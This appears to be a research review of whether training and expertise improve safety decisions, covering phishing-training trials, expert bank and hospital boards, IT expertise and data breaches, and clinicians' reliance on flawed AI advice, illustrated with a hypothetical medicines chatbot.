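The content of the email mattered far more than training. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about changes to holiday policy. At those rates, a company that sent the holiday email in January and the password email in June would see clicks fall by more than 90%, and could easily credit its training for the drop. Ho and colleagues suggest this is one reason earlier studies without an untrained comparison group reported larger benefits.

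The hospital system also required all staff to complete an online security course every year. When a fake email arrived, some had finished the course within the past month and others more than a year before, because they had joined at different times. The two groups were equally likely to click. Everyone had to take the course, so the comparison can't rule out a lasting benefit that all staff shared. But in earlier research, people's scores on security quizzes fell back to where they started within four or five months of training, so if the annual course had taught something useful, people who had just taken it should have done better.

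Ho and colleagues think embedded training failed partly because people ignored it. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. The training also reached few people at a time, because only about 10% of staff fell for a typical fake email and the rest received no training. Yet 56% of staff clicked at least once over the eight months, so people who passed one test could still fail a later one.

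Staff who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who started one but didn't finish. Ho and colleagues see some evidence that the training caused this, because people who finished the reading version did no better than those who didn't. But the interactive version was harder to finish, since people had to answer every question. Those who finished may therefore have been unusually careful to begin with, which Ho and colleagues accept is possible.

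### Training that made things worse

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a 15-month trial at a large company that works in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. A randomly chosen half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. The company also randomly split all the employees into three equal groups, whose fake emails had no warning, a short warning or a detailed warning at the top. In the table, "dangerous actions" are those that go further than a click, such as entering a password.

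| What employees received | Clicks | Dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| No training page | 3,087 | 2,155 |
| Training page after a mistake | 3,593 | 2,730 |
| No warning | 3,964 | 2,994 |
| Short warning | 1,427 | 998 |
| Detailed warning | 1,289 | 893 |

Employees in the training half clicked 16% more often and took 27% more dangerous actions. Lain and colleagues suggest that the training page gave people a false sense of security. Among those who remembered seeing the page and answered a questionnaire, 43% said it made them feel safe and 40% chose the statement that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the page had blocked a real attack. Only 151 of the 1,000 people asked completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is much less certain than the result.

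If the explanation is right, an AI course could give an executive the same false sense of security.

The company didn't require anyone to read the training page, so the trial didn't test compulsory training. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tested it in a smaller trial with 4,554 employees of a partner company, described in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*. This time, training did reduce later mistakes, but an email warning people of consequences worked at least as well. Lain and colleagues conclude that the training helped by reminding people about phishing, not by teaching them anything. Requiring the most vulnerable employees to complete the training did not significantly help them, and neither did rewards for reporting fake emails.

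Other studies have had similar results. Ho and colleagues describe a trial that found no significant difference between trained and untrained staff. They also describe research at another American healthcare system, where people who had failed at least five tests had to take an intensive course but continued to fail more often than their colleagues. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reproduced the negative result on a large scale. Their poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?* (2025), describes about 4,000 people at a financial technology company.

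Researchers still debate whether training works. Many laboratory experiments have found that phishing training helps, and in some of them volunteers spent 15 minutes on material that hospital staff closed within seconds. Training may therefore work for people who pay attention to it. *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026) presents three experts' views on why many programmes fail to change behaviour and how to measure them better.

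### Changing the system instead

The warnings in the 2021 trial worked much better than training. The short warning cut clicks by 64% and the detailed one by 67%, a difference small enough to be chance. A warning appears when the reader has to decide whether to click, so they don't have to remember an earlier course.

These figures may be too optimistic. The company put warnings only on its own fake emails, not on suspicious real ones, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. In normal use, warnings would also appear on harmless emails, and people might start to ignore them.

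Lain and colleagues also gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports of fake emails arrived within five minutes. In the last five months of the study, employees' reports also exposed 252 real phishing campaigns. The IT department could then deal with an attack for everyone, even though many employees would still have fallen for it.

Other changes make a mistake less harmful. A password manager won't fill in a password on a fake website. A hardware security key is a physical device required at login, so a thief can't get in with the password alone. Ho and colleagues think technical measures like these would probably be a better use of money than training, although they didn't test them and they note that password managers and security keys can be awkward to use.

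The company could do something similar for the medicines chatbot. It could program its release system to block a launch until the chatbot has answered 400 questions about dangerous drug combinations in each language. It could also run every answer through a separate drug database that adds missing warnings. Either measure would work even when the head of products was tired or under pressure from the sales department.

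But somebody has to decide to build these safeguards, set the threshold and refuse requests to switch them off. Those decisions are slower and more deliberate than clicking on an email, so an executive's knowledge may matter more than it does for phishing. The trials tested ordinary staff, so they are only weak evidence about directors with IT knowledge or about the security training that European rules now require of some managers. However, most staff learned little from phishing tests with embedded training, even though the tests gave them the frequent practice and immediate feedback that executives rarely get.

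## Do directors and executives who know the field make safer decisions?

Leaders who have worked in a field seem to oversee it better than those who haven't, but they don't always make it safer. Very little of the evidence concerns certificates. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk, and their shares fell further during it. In Chile, hospital deaths fell after a reform brought in chief executives who had studied management, and some studies link chief executives with IT experience to fewer data breaches.

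These studies come closest to the question because the people in them hold real authority, unlike most of the staff in the phishing trials. But they are weaker than the trials in that nobody assigns directors to companies at random, so researchers mostly have to work with correlations.

The studies also measure different kinds of knowledge. Some count jobs and others count degrees, but few count certificates, because few directors have one. Among 239 directors on the cybersecurity committees of 62 companies, 16 had practical experience, five had completed training or a certification, and one had formal education in the subject. Five people are too few to show how certificates affect boards.

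### Finance chiefs and corrected accounts

The best evidence on an executive's own credential comes from accounting. A chief financial officer (CFO) is responsible for a company's accounts. If the company finds a serious error in its published accounts, it has to restate them by publishing a corrected version.

Aier and colleagues (2005), in *The Financial Expertise of CFOs and Accounting Restatements*, matched companies that restated their earnings between 1997 and 2002 with companies of similar size, in the same industry and year, that did not. They recorded each CFO's years as a CFO, experience at other companies, and any advanced degree such as an MBA or credential such as the CPA. Companies were less likely to restate if their CFO had more years as a CFO, an MBA or a CPA.

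The researchers used the background of whoever was CFO when the company made the original error, not when the company corrected it. Otherwise, a company that hired a better-qualified CFO after discovering an error would have made qualifications look harmful.

American companies may appoint a CFO who is not a CPA, so the credential can distinguish candidates. But it is a poor proxy for an AI certificate, which takes far less work to earn. The result may also be a selection effect, because a company that insists on a CPA probably also pays for careful bookkeepers and strict auditors, and matching on size and industry doesn't remove that difference.

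Restatements also include only the errors that somebody found. CPA Practice Advisor's *Accounting Expertise in C-Suite Increases Likelihood of Misstatements* (2018) reported on later research that called accounting competence among top executives a "two-edged sword", because it can improve a company's reporting or subvert it. Someone who knows the rules well also knows how much leeway they allow. Similarly, a head of products who understands testing could write the questions most likely to expose the chatbot's missed drug warnings, or questions it is sure to pass.

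### Expert directors at American banks

After 2008, many reformers blamed the crisis on bank directors who did not understand what their banks were buying. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) tested this idea on American banks and found close to the opposite.

The study covered independent directors, who have no management job at the bank. A director counted as an expert if she worked, or had worked, in a financial firm, in a finance job elsewhere, as a professional investor, or as a professor of a subject such as finance or accounting. The definition was based on careers rather than exams. An earlier version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covers banks with more than $1 billion in assets from 2003 to 2008. Only about a quarter of the independent directors were experts,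 and more than a fifth of the banks had no expert independent directors.

Before the crisis, the share prices of banks with more experts swung more from day to day. Among the larger banks, those with more experts also held less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Their shares did better than other banks' in 2006 and worse in 2007 and 2008. Bank shares lost 40% on average over those two years, and a bank with one standard deviation more expertise lost about five percentage points more.

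When the researchers controlled for each bank's property loans, deposits and mortgage securities, the link between expertise and share prices during the crisis disappeared in the full sample but remained among banks above the median size. Expertise was unrelated to whether a bank received government rescue money.

### How knowledge can raise risk

Experts may take more risk because they understand who pays when a risk goes wrong. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets, funded by $95 million in government-insured deposits and $5 million from shareholders. A trader proposes a bet with an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $15 million. The bet loses $2.5 million on average, so it is bad for society.

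But the shareholders can lose only their $5 million, and the government pays the other $10 million if the bet fails. With an even chance of gaining $10 million or losing $5 million, they gain $2.5 million on average. A director who can't follow these figures may be scared off by the possible $15 million loss, while one who can will see that the bet is a good one for the shareholders, whose interests she represents.

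Minton and colleagues think the experts supported risks that made sense for shareholders at the time but turned out badly. The size pattern fits this explanation, since investors expect governments to rescue big banks more readily than small ones.

Another explanation is that banks with an appetite for risk recruited experts to help them. The researchers ruled out one version of this, in which a powerful chief executive picks experts who will approve whatever he wants. But boards changed too little for them to track individual banks through those changes, and they warn against reading the results as cause and effect. They also concede that risk-hungry banks might have done even worse without experts.

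The same reasoning applies to the medicines chatbot. Patients who miss a warning may never complain, so the company may face few of the consequences. If the head of products is trying to maximise profit, knowing the exact failure rate would help her judge how much risk the company can get away with. A course that teaches her to estimate risks would make patients safer only if she, or someone with power over her, cares about the harm to them.

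### German supervisory boards

In Germany, banks with financially experienced boards fared better in the same crisis. Large German companies have a supervisory board that appoints and monitors the managers. Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, examined the careers of 593 supervisory board members at the 29 largest German banks. They scored each member on 14 criteria covering education, financial experience and management experience, with one point for each criterion met, and averaged the scores for each board.

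Hau and Thum then compared the scores with losses from the start of 2007 to the autumn of 2008 at the 25 banks with usable figures. Boards with more financial experience had smaller losses relative to the bank's assets. Hau and Thum report that losses were 46% smaller when a board had one standard deviation more experience, but because their scale is logarithmic, 37% is more accurate. Education and management experience had no statistically significant link with losses. With only 25 banks, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of either, but the result suggests that a degree helped directors less than having worked in finance did.

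Much of the contrast was between private and state-owned banks. Relative to their size, state-owned banks lost about three times as much as private banks. Politicians and officials filled many of their board seats. Only 2.6% of the owners' representatives on those boards had experience of American financial markets, compared with 20.9% at private banks. Many of these banks had bought American mortgage investments.

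A reckless chief executive might choose weak directors, so recklessness could have caused both the weak board and the losses. Hau and Thum therefore based their estimate on state ownership and the share of political appointees, which a chief executive cannot easily control, and still found a link between weak boards and losses.

This method works only if state ownership affected losses solely through the directors' knowledge, which is doubtful. The regional state banks needed almost €9 billion from their public owners between 1991 and 2005, so they had problems long before the crisis. Hau and Thum reply that political owners should, if anything, prefer local lending and low risk.

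Perhaps the German and American results differ because the boards started with different levels of expertise. A board with almost no financial experience may buy things it can't value, and one knowledgeable member could stop that, whereas a board that already understands the business may use extra expertise to take more risk deliberately.

Pressure from shareholders can't be the whole explanation. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) studied 200 German regional cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on the board took more risk and performed no better. Customers own these banks and have equal votes, so pressure to gamble on behalf of shareholders is probably weaker there. Froneberg and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on the boards.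 The experiments on overclaiming suggest the same danger for people who feel like experts.

Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, list later studies from around the world and conclude that most link competent boards to better performance. Their table omits the American and cooperative-bank results above, which point the other way on risk. Most of the listed studies measure profit, which is not the same as safety.

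In the table, financial experience was usually associated with higher returns, but the results for training and education were mixed, with higher returns in Ghana, lower returns in China and no clear difference in India. In two studies of Portuguese banks, better-educated boards were associated with lower returns on assets but higher returns on shareholders' equity. A bank can produce that pattern by borrowing more, which raises risk.

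Germany also tried to raise the standard by law. Since 2009 it has required the members of a bank's supervisory board to have, between them, the knowledge, skills and experience to do their job, and the financial regulator, BaFin, can check. Hau and colleagues scored the 17 surviving banks again in 2023. Most boards had improved only slightly, the ranking of banks had changed little, and state-owned banks still lagged far behind. BaFin has rejected very few candidates since 2010. Hau and colleagues attribute this to the vague wording of the standard, which gives BaFin little power to turn anyone away.

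### Hospital managers

Hospital executives' decisions affect whether patients survive, and hospitals record deaths. In *Healthy business?* (2019), Bloom, Lemos and colleagues collected data on hospital management in nine countries. Hospitals closer to universities that taught both medicine and business had lower death rates from heart attacks, better management practices and more managers with MBAs.

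Distance is useful here because hospitals rarely choose their sites to suit their future managers. If graduates tend to work near where they studied, hospitals near a business school will have more trained managers for reasons unrelated to their patients. But universities tend to be in prosperous cities, where patients may be healthier and doctors better. Bloom and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing distance to universities that have both a medical school and a business school with distance to those that have only one. Being near just a medical school or just a business school did not bring the same advantage.

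Still, cities with both kinds of school may differ from other cities in ways that nobody measured. The study also can't show that the MBAs themselves saved lives, since nearby hospitals could benefit from the universities in other ways, such as research partnerships.

The evidence from Chile is stronger because a policy change altered who ran its public hospitals. In *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, Muñoz and Otero (2025) studied a reform that introduced competitive recruitment and better pay for hospital chief executives. According to Columbia Business School, they used data from more than 180 hospitals and traced the education and careers of every public hospital manager from 2005 to 2019.

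Under the reform, hospitals replaced doctors who had no management training with chief executives who had studied management. The reform cut hospital deaths by 8%, and changes in the mix of patients did not explain the fall. At a death rate of 25 per 1,000 patients, that would mean two fewer deaths. The improvement came from hospitals that recruited better people. In an earlier version of the research, the new managers used medical resources more efficiently and improved staff management.

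This does not show that sending the existing chief executives on a management course would have saved as many lives. The hospitals hired different people, through a more demanding selection process and at higher pay, so selection may explain most of the gain.

Surprisingly, the chief executives who lost their positions were doctors who knew more about medicine than most of their replacements did, but lacked training in running an organisation. For an AI company, this weakens the case for assuming that the person who knows most about the models will make the best decisions about releasing them.

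Changing the chief executive doesn't always matter so much. In the English National Health Service, economists found little evidence that individual chief executives affected their hospitals' results, even though the hospitals paid some of them much more than others. This may be because English hospitals already had capable managers or gave them less freedom to make changes.

### Technology experts and data breaches

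Data breaches are the closest thing to AI incidents that researchers can count across thousands of companies. Haislip and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, studied breaches between 2005 and 2017. Companies whose CEO or CFO had IT expertise had fewer breaches. Companies with a chief information officer among their top managers had fewer breaches of every type they examined. The results held when they compared companies that were similar in other measured respects.

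Li, Krause and Withers (2026), in *The Influence of CEO and Board Information Technology Expertise*, studied Fortune 500 companies, America's largest by revenue, from 2009 to 2018. They looked at whether the chief executive had worked in IT and whether directors also sat on the boards of technology companies. Both were associated with a lower risk of a breach in the larger of these companies, compared with the smaller ones, and each strengthened the effect of the other.

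One reason could be that a large company has the staff and money to act on what its leaders notice. But even the smaller companies in this sample were huge, so the result is weak evidence about an AI start-up with 50 employees. The leaders' knowledge again came from jobs and contacts, not certificates.

A much larger sample shows the opposite pattern. Frank's doctoral dissertation at Drexel University, *Board technology expertise and data breaches*, analysed 70,606 firm-years (one company observed for one year) between 2004 and 2021, with 1,080 confirmed breaches. Companies with a technology or cybersecurity committee, or with directors who had backgrounds in fields such as technology, cybersecurity and consulting, were more likely to have had a breach.

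Frank's explanation is reverse causation, meaning that breaches lead companies to appoint experts. An invented example shows how strong this can be. Suppose experts have no effect on breaches, and 100 of 1,000 companies suffer one. Afterwards, 40 of those 100 appoint an expert, as do 45 of the other 900. Of the 85 companies that now have an expert, 47% have had a breach, compared with 7% of the 915 without one. The rate is about seven times as high among companies with experts, even though the experts had no effect on it.

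Comparing each company with itself over time removes some of this distortion. When Frank did this, companies with cybersecurity committees had fewer breaches. She found no equally clear benefit from directors' backgrounds. Expert boards, like certified managers, may also notice breaches that others miss.

*Corporate Cybersecurity Governance*, a conference paper, counts directors with an IT-related degree in a sample of 22,106 firm-years between 2010 and 2021, which includes 428 attacks. The share of these directors had no significant link with the total number of breaches, but a higher share was associated with fewer phishing attacks, fewer attacks through misconfigured systems and less unauthorised access. The reduction was between 5.5% and 7.5% for a one-standard-deviation increase in expertise.

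These are small effects on rare events. Phishing attacks occurred in about three of every 1,000 firm-years, so a 6% reduction would prevent one attack in roughly 5,500 firm-years. Almost no companies had a director with an IT degree, so the estimates depend on a small number of boards. The paper also tests several types of attack, which increases the chance that some results will look significant by luck.

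The paper confirms that boards tend to add directors with IT degrees after an attack, and it reports fewer breaches afterwards. The drop could reflect learning, but a company will often have a better year after an unusually bad one, whoever joins the board. The paper also recommends IT training for existing directors, but it measured only degrees, so it has no evidence on whether training would work.

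### Inside the boardroom

None of these studies shows what an expert director does differently. Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026), in *Inexpert Supervision*, tried to find out by interviewing 38 people about how boards oversee cybersecurity. Twenty were directors, five of whom had been directly responsible for managing cybersecurity. The other 18 were security executives and senior consultants who advise boards.

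Directors with and without expertise received regular reports from the chief information security officer, asked questions, hired outside reviewers and took training. Lowry and colleagues conclude that, when directors lack expertise, these steps often amount to symbolic oversight, in which they follow the accepted procedure but cannot detect or correct a problem. The directors interviewed were sincere, and many were anxious about suffering the next big breach, whereas earlier researchers had mostly treated symbolic oversight as a show for outsiders.

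The clearest example is the questions directors ask. Most of the experts said that directors without expertise tend to ask how things are going, or whether an attack in the news could happen to their own company. Some work from lists of questions published by directors' associations. A consultant pointed out that anybody can download a good first question, but expertise shows in the follow-up questions, which depend on the answer. One expert director described some briefings as "a dialogue of the deaf", in which the board nods and thanks a CISO it has not understood.

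Directors without expertise also rely on the CISO to teach them what to look for. In several companies, the CISO told the board what a good security programme looks like, or how ambitious its target should be. One CISO gave the board a list of questions to ask him or her. Lowry and colleagues call this circular governance, because the person under scrutiny decides how the scrutiny works. If the head of products wrote the board's questions about the chatbot, she might not include one about how many Spanish questions her team had tested.

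One director's effort did not make up for a lack of expertise. The director volunteered to meet the security managers every two months for a detailed review, but the company's chief information officer said these meetings amounted to three or four hours of training for the director. At another company, an expert director asked for an independent review of security. The chief information security officer there admitted that the company would never have had the review without this pressure, and thought it was one of the better things to have happened to them.

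Reports to boards may also be misleading. One CISO described an earlier boss who always said to present the department's performance in the best possible light. Lowry and colleagues asked 33 other CISOs what share of CISOs filter their reports to make themselves or their superiors look better, and the median answer was 40%. The figure is rough, because only about 2% of the people invited replied and they were guessing about their colleagues, but only one of the 33 thought nobody did it.

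The interviews show a wide gap between directors without expertise and everyone else.

| View | Directors without expertise | Expert directors | Executives and consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise substantially affects directors' questions | 3 of 13 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 13 |
| CISOs filtering their reports is a concern | about a third | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |
| Effective oversight requires expertise | 5 of 15 | 4 of 5 | 12 of 16 |

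These views could be self-serving, since experts say that expertise matters and directors without it say that it doesn't. Lowry and colleagues accept that such bias is likely. The executives' support for expertise gives some reason to trust the experts, since a more knowledgeable board would make the executives' own jobs harder. In one joint interview, a director said he couldn't see how an expert would improve oversight, and his own CISO disagreed.

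The larger weakness is that the interviews did not measure whether companies with expert directors suffered fewer or less serious attacks. The findings explain how ignorance could weaken oversight, and they fit the studies that linked expertise to fewer breaches, but they don't show how much difference expertise makes.

### The case against adding experts

Directors without expertise had reasonable arguments against appointing specialists. A specialist may have little to offer on the rest of the company's business. Technical knowledge goes out of date, so an expert from five years ago may not be one today. Other directors might leave the subject to the expert and stop thinking about it. Several directors thought broad business judgement, with help from outside consultants, was enough.

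Another research team reached a similar conclusion after interviewing more than 75 directors and executives who deal with boards. In April 2026 it advised boards to concentrate on choosing good security leaders, giving them the means to do their job and replacing those who fail, rather than on recruiting cybersecurity experts or on training that soon goes out of date. Directors can judge a CISO by how clearly she briefs them and how she behaves during a real or simulated attack. Even a director who served as the technology specialist on several boards told the team he struggled to keep up with AI and cybersecurity.

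Despite their different headlines, both teams think that most boards lack expertise and that ticking off recommended practices does not make a company secure. Both are also skeptical of short courses. Several of the experts whom Lowry and colleagues interviewed doubted that brief training could give a director enough knowledge for real oversight, and one insisted that even a general technology background was not the same as knowing cybersecurity. These are opinions, not measurements, but they come from people who have sat through many board briefings, and they count against relying on the short AI courses now sold to directors.

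Researchers disagree over whether someone who doesn't know the field can tell a good specialist from a persuasive one. The team that advises against adding experts thinks experienced executives can, because they have judged people throughout their careers. Lowry and colleagues have reasons to doubt this. A consultant told them about talented CISOs who charmed boards into feeling at ease when things were going badly, and expert directors said they could tell when a report avoided the main problem. Some of the experts also warned that a board without expertise can't easily judge the consultants it hires.

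In *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise* (2025), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Lowry and colleagues suggest a board expert for companies that face high cybersecurity risks, but not for every company. They expect similar problems to arise in the oversight of AI.

Simulated attacks could settle part of the disagreement, because a board doesn't have to take the CISO's word for how one went. A director who knows nothing about networks can see that the company took nine hours to notice an intruder. But the CISO shouldn't choose the scenario or grade the result, or the board will again be relying on the CISO to judge the CISO's own work. The health company's board could likewise hire outside pharmacists to test the chatbot and report directly to the directors. The directors would still have to know enough to ask which languages the pharmacists had tested.

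## Do people trained in AI judge it better?

Directors with expertise usually gained it over years of work, but sellers of AI courses promise to teach executives enough in a few days. Experiments have not yet shown that such courses improve judgement. Doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when ChatGPT gave them bad advice, but the trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the training helped. In other studies, people who knew more about AI were sometimes more cautious and sometimes more overconfident.

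Researchers can judge an AI course by what people know afterwards, how they treat a single answer from an AI, or what they decide about deploying a whole system. Nearly all the experiments on AI concern single answers, and none had participants make a safety decision like the one about the medicines chatbot.

### Doctors who had taken an AI course

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of it with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o alongside the usual sources. For a randomly chosen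 half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

Doctors given error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given flawed ones. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each case where it appeared. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the bad advice.

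The trial compared trained doctors given good advice with trained doctors given bad advice, so it can't show whether training helped. Bad advice might have hurt untrained doctors' performance twice as much, or exactly as much. But even after 20 hours of training, including practice at criticising AI answers, doctors were far from immune to bad advice.

It also doesn't show that these doctors would have done better without AI. In an earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 doctors completed the study after similar training. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The lower score is well below the 73.3% that doctors scored with flawed advice in the later trial, although the cases may have differed in difficulty.

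American doctors gained much less from AI. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 doctors without first giving them an AI course. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% with a language model and 74% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors.

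In the earlier Pakistani trial, the model alone also outscored the doctors who used it, by 11.5 points. So the Pakistani doctors closed about 70% of the gap between unaided doctors and the model, while the Americans closed about an eighth of theirs. The AI course could explain the difference, but the Pakistani doctors also scored much lower without help, which gave them more reason to accept the model's suggestions, and the trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

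A doctor who simply copied the model would have closed the whole gap in either country. When an AI is usually right, a course that taught people only to trust it would raise their scores, even though that trust would hurt them whenever the AI was wrong. To show whether a course improves judgement, a trial therefore has to give both right and wrong AI advice to both trained and untrained people.

### Checking the answer

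AI courses usually tell people to check an answer against its sources. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) suggests that this is hard to do well. A language model raised the accuracy of 46 doctors from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors also rated whether the sources it cited supported its answer. When they thought a source did, they accepted correct advice 77% of the time but resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time. Otherwise, they accepted correct advice 34% of the time and resisted incorrect advice 92% of the time.

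Some of that difference may arise because doctors who already believe an answer are more likely to read a source as supporting it. Either way, most of the wrong answers doctors accepted looked well supported. Explanations from the AI may not solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when they saw a visual explanation of each recommendation.

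Experience in the subject itself seems to offer some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

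Experienced radiologists could check the AI's opinion against their own, and a general AI course doesn't give people that ability. Similarly, a pharmacist who knows nothing about language models might notice that the medicines chatbot left out a warning, when someone with an AI governance certificate would overlook it. But even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong.

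Teachers are trying more direct kinds of practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students hear a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then work with a chatbot in a purpose-built web application. The exercise at least lets them practise the skill.

Chiang and Yin (2022) studied how teaching laypeople about machine learning affects their reliance on models. Even a clear benefit for laypeople might not carry over to executives, who have more at stake and more advisers.

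### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of the tail. Most then received a recommendation from a simulated adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

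Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining quiz questions, experience with AI tools and how much they had heard about the subject. People with the least background switched their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. The proposed explanation is that beginners come to believe in AI before they learn enough to see its limits.

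If the same happens to individuals as they learn, a short course could make a complete novice more likely to follow bad advice. But the study compares different people and doesn't follow anyone through a course. The high end of the curve is also uncertain, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, and the 16% is a prediction from a fitted curve.

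Switching isn't always a mistake either, since the measure includes people who moved to the right answer as well as those who moved to the wrong one. In the practice rounds, participants identified 53% of the aircraft correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, and it's hard to tell from the study whether they switched for that reason or because they trusted machines too much.

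The participants closest to future leaders were cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who all learn to work with AI as part of their course. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier public sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public group, after adjusting for factors such as age, sex and performance in practice.

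The cadets also paid attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told that it had been tested extensively, and 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. The public changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). A head of products needs to pay similar attention to testing when a team tells her that a system is ready.

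It is much less clear that AI training produced these differences. Cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its students. The public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took it in 2025. The cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. Most importantly, once the researchers controlled for group, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. Military training, selection or a general reluctance to change one's mind could explain the results at least as well as AI knowledge.

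Too little trust can also kill people. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output. A course that only made people suspicious of AI could therefore do harm.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at about the same rate, roughly 45%. That rate is probably a poor measure of distrust, because it seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had nothing to change. For the public, it is based on 1,592 trials, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which those participants received any AI advice.

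### Overrating the result

Even people who use AI well may not know how well they are doing. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, asked 246 Americans to solve 20 logic problems from the law school admission test with help from GPT-4o. Participants got 13.0 right on average, compared with 9.5 in a large earlier group who worked without AI, but they thought they had got 16.5 right.

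The participants also filled in a questionnaire about their AI literacy. Those who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores by more (correlation 0.21) but did not score any better. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

The study can't show that a course in AI would make people overconfident, because it didn't teach anybody about AI. The correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the differences in overestimation between people, and the questionnaire's two other parts, on critical appraisal and practical use, had no significant link with it. The questionnaire also measured what people believed about their own knowledge. Someone inclined to rate herself highly will do so on both the questionnaire and the logic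 test, just as people who felt like financial experts claimed to know invented terms.

In a second study with 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues offered a small bonus for accurate self-assessment and added a group without AI. People with AI overestimated their score by 3.8 questions, and people without it by 3.9. Much of the overconfidence in the first study may therefore have had little to do with AI. The AI users in the first study also overestimated ChatGPT. They estimated afterwards that it would have solved 17.7 problems by itself, but it averaged 13.7.

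Most users asked ChatGPT only one question per problem, and many copied the problem in and accepted the answer. Daniela da Silva Fernandes suggests that AI systems could ask users to explain their reasoning, to help them notice what they had not understood. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested a related idea in a larger experiment. It split 704 participants into a group without AI, a group with AI alone, and groups with AI plus feedback to make them reflect on their thinking, rewards for effort, or both. None of this significantly changed how accurately people predicted their score on a final test.

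People in that experiment tended to underestimate their scores on a six-question test by half a question to one question. Overconfidence is evidently not a fixed trait of people who use AI, and may depend on how hard the task is and whether they have the AI's help during the test.

### Showing developers a code of ethics

AI credentials often come with a code of conduct, so it matters whether reading one changes what people do. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, publishes a code meant to guide ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code's effect on the decisions of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

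Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers randomly told some of them that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told others that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then chose between two actions in each of 11 situations, involving issues such as collecting users' data and being honest with a customer.

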